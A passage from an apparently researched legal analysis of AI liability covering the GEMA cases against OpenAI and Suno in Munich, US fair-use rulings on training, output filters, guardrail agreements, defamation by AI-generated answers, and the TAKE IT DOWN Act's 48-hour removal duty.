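The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) still described the case as under appeal on 19 August. GEMA can enforce the orders in the meantime if it posts €200,000 in security for each one.

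### When copies are rare

The same chamber of the Munich court ruled against Suno, an AI music generator, on 31 July 2026 and again made separate orders about the weights and the outputs (LG München I, 2026). GEMA argued that Suno's safeguards could at most prevent copies in the output and did not address memorisation.

In GEMA's case against Suno, some of the copies were hard to obtain. GEMA's side entered the same prompt 176 times to get the version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" that it used in court. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) explains that this difficulty defeated one of GEMA's claims, which required that members of the public could get the work whenever they chose. It did not defeat the claim about the copy in the model or a broader claim about communicating the works to the public. A lower leak rate can therefore narrow an operator's liability for outputs without affecting its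 liability for the weights.

European courts have reached different findings on whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* contrasts the Munich ruling with a November 2025 decision by the High Court of England and Wales, which found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images in its weights. The two findings need not conflict, because the courts considered different models and evidence, and models differ in how much they memorise. The Suno judgment is open to appeal.

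### Why filters matter to fair use

American copyright law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use". Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on books was fair use.

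The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both relied on evidence that the models did not reproduce the books for users. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that infringing text had reached users, and the judge noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent this. In *Kadrey*, testers who tried to extract the plaintiffs' books from Meta's Llama models got no more than about 50 words. An effective filter can therefore help a company defend the training itself in the United States, but in Munich it helps only with the outputs.

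The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training, which took place in the United States, and reached the opposite result. SKW Schwarz reports that the court cited the *Bartz* judge's remark that infringing outputs would have changed that case. Suno's outputs did resemble the originals. According to PPC Land, the court thought the effect on the market would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close copy, because Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month. If each visitor had entered one prompt, Suno would have produced about 12,600 close copies at that rate.

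How well a filter works is therefore a question of fact that can decide a case. Within three months of the *Bartz* ruling, Ahmed and colleagues had extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter book from one of Anthropic's models. Liu and Mireshghallah argue that their fine-tuning results undermine a premise of the fair use rulings. Their argument is strongest against companies that sell fine-tuning. A court may give less weight to an extraction that takes an expert hundreds of attempts, because few readers would get a novel that way instead of buying it.

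Filters also do not address how a company acquired its training data. The judge in *Bartz* held that downloading pirated books was not fair use. SKW Schwarz reports that the case ended on 20 July 2026 with a court-approved settlement of about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books.

### Guardrails by agreement

In another American case, the parties made an existing filter a formal interim measure. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over song lyrics in Claude's answers. In January 2025, a federal judge in California approved an agreement in which Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models. If the publishers find that the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic, which must promptly investigate and say either how it will fix the problem or that it does not intend to. The judge can settle disputes about the agreement.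 Anthropic did not admit liability.

The agreement did not settle whether Anthropic could train on the lyrics. In March 2025 the judge refused to forbid such training while the case continued, because the publishers had not shown that it would cause them irreparable harm.

This is a better interim measure than a filter that nobody outside the company knows about. It specifies who can report a failure, covers new models, and gives a judge the power to intervene. But it sets no maximum leak rate and leaves much of the testing to the publishers.

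### False statements, before and after notice

German courts have traditionally treated a search engine as only indirectly responsible for the pages it lists. The operator becomes liable only once someone notifies it of an obvious violation (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Google relied on this rule when two German publishing companies went to court over false claims about them in its AI Overviews. According to TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically.

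The Munich court rejected that argument on 28 May 2026 in LG München I (2026), holding Google directly liable on the grounds that AI Overviews are Google's own content. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the overviews were newly worded and included claims that appeared in none of the sources. It added that treating them as search results would have left people harmed by such claims with no legal remedy. Bernklau's failed criminal complaint had exposed a similar gap.

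Google also argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. DW reports that the judges disagreed, because the overview made sense on its own and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable.

The court issued a preliminary injunction that prohibits Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Suppression is therefore enough to comply if it works reliably. But under direct liability, an operator is responsible for the first false answer as well as any that follow a complaint, and a filter added later only prevents repetition. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reported in July that Google planned to appeal.

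American defamation law depends more on fault. A private person usually has to show that the publisher was at least negligent, while a public figure has to show that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that risk. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors, and that Walters had proved neither fault nor harm. Walters had also never asked OpenAI for a correction.

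Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, saying its AI models had falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. He based much of his case on his repeated complaints to Google, which went back to 2023, and said the models had continued to make the accusations despite them. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had used its developer tools to provoke the false answers and had not identified anyone they had misled.

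The notice argument is strong because a company that has received the exact false statement can no longer say it didn't know about it. No general American rule sets a deadline for the company to respond. A person who wants to rely on notice should send the company the question put to the model, its full answer, the date, and proof that the claim is false, and keep a copy.

### Forty-eight hours

The shortest deadline comes from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law of May 2025 on intimate images published without consent. It covers real photographs and videos as well as realistic fakes made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces this.

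The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent. The person does not have to prove how someone made the image or which model they used.

The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host material from their users, and to those that regularly publish such images. It does not apply to email or internet access providers. A social network is clearly covered, and an image generator with a public gallery may be too. A chatbot that only answers users privately does not obviously fit the definition.

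Even a covered platform has to remove only the image and its copies. The Act's 48-hour duty does not require anyone to change the model that produced the image, so the same model may be able to make another one. The person would then have to send a new request.
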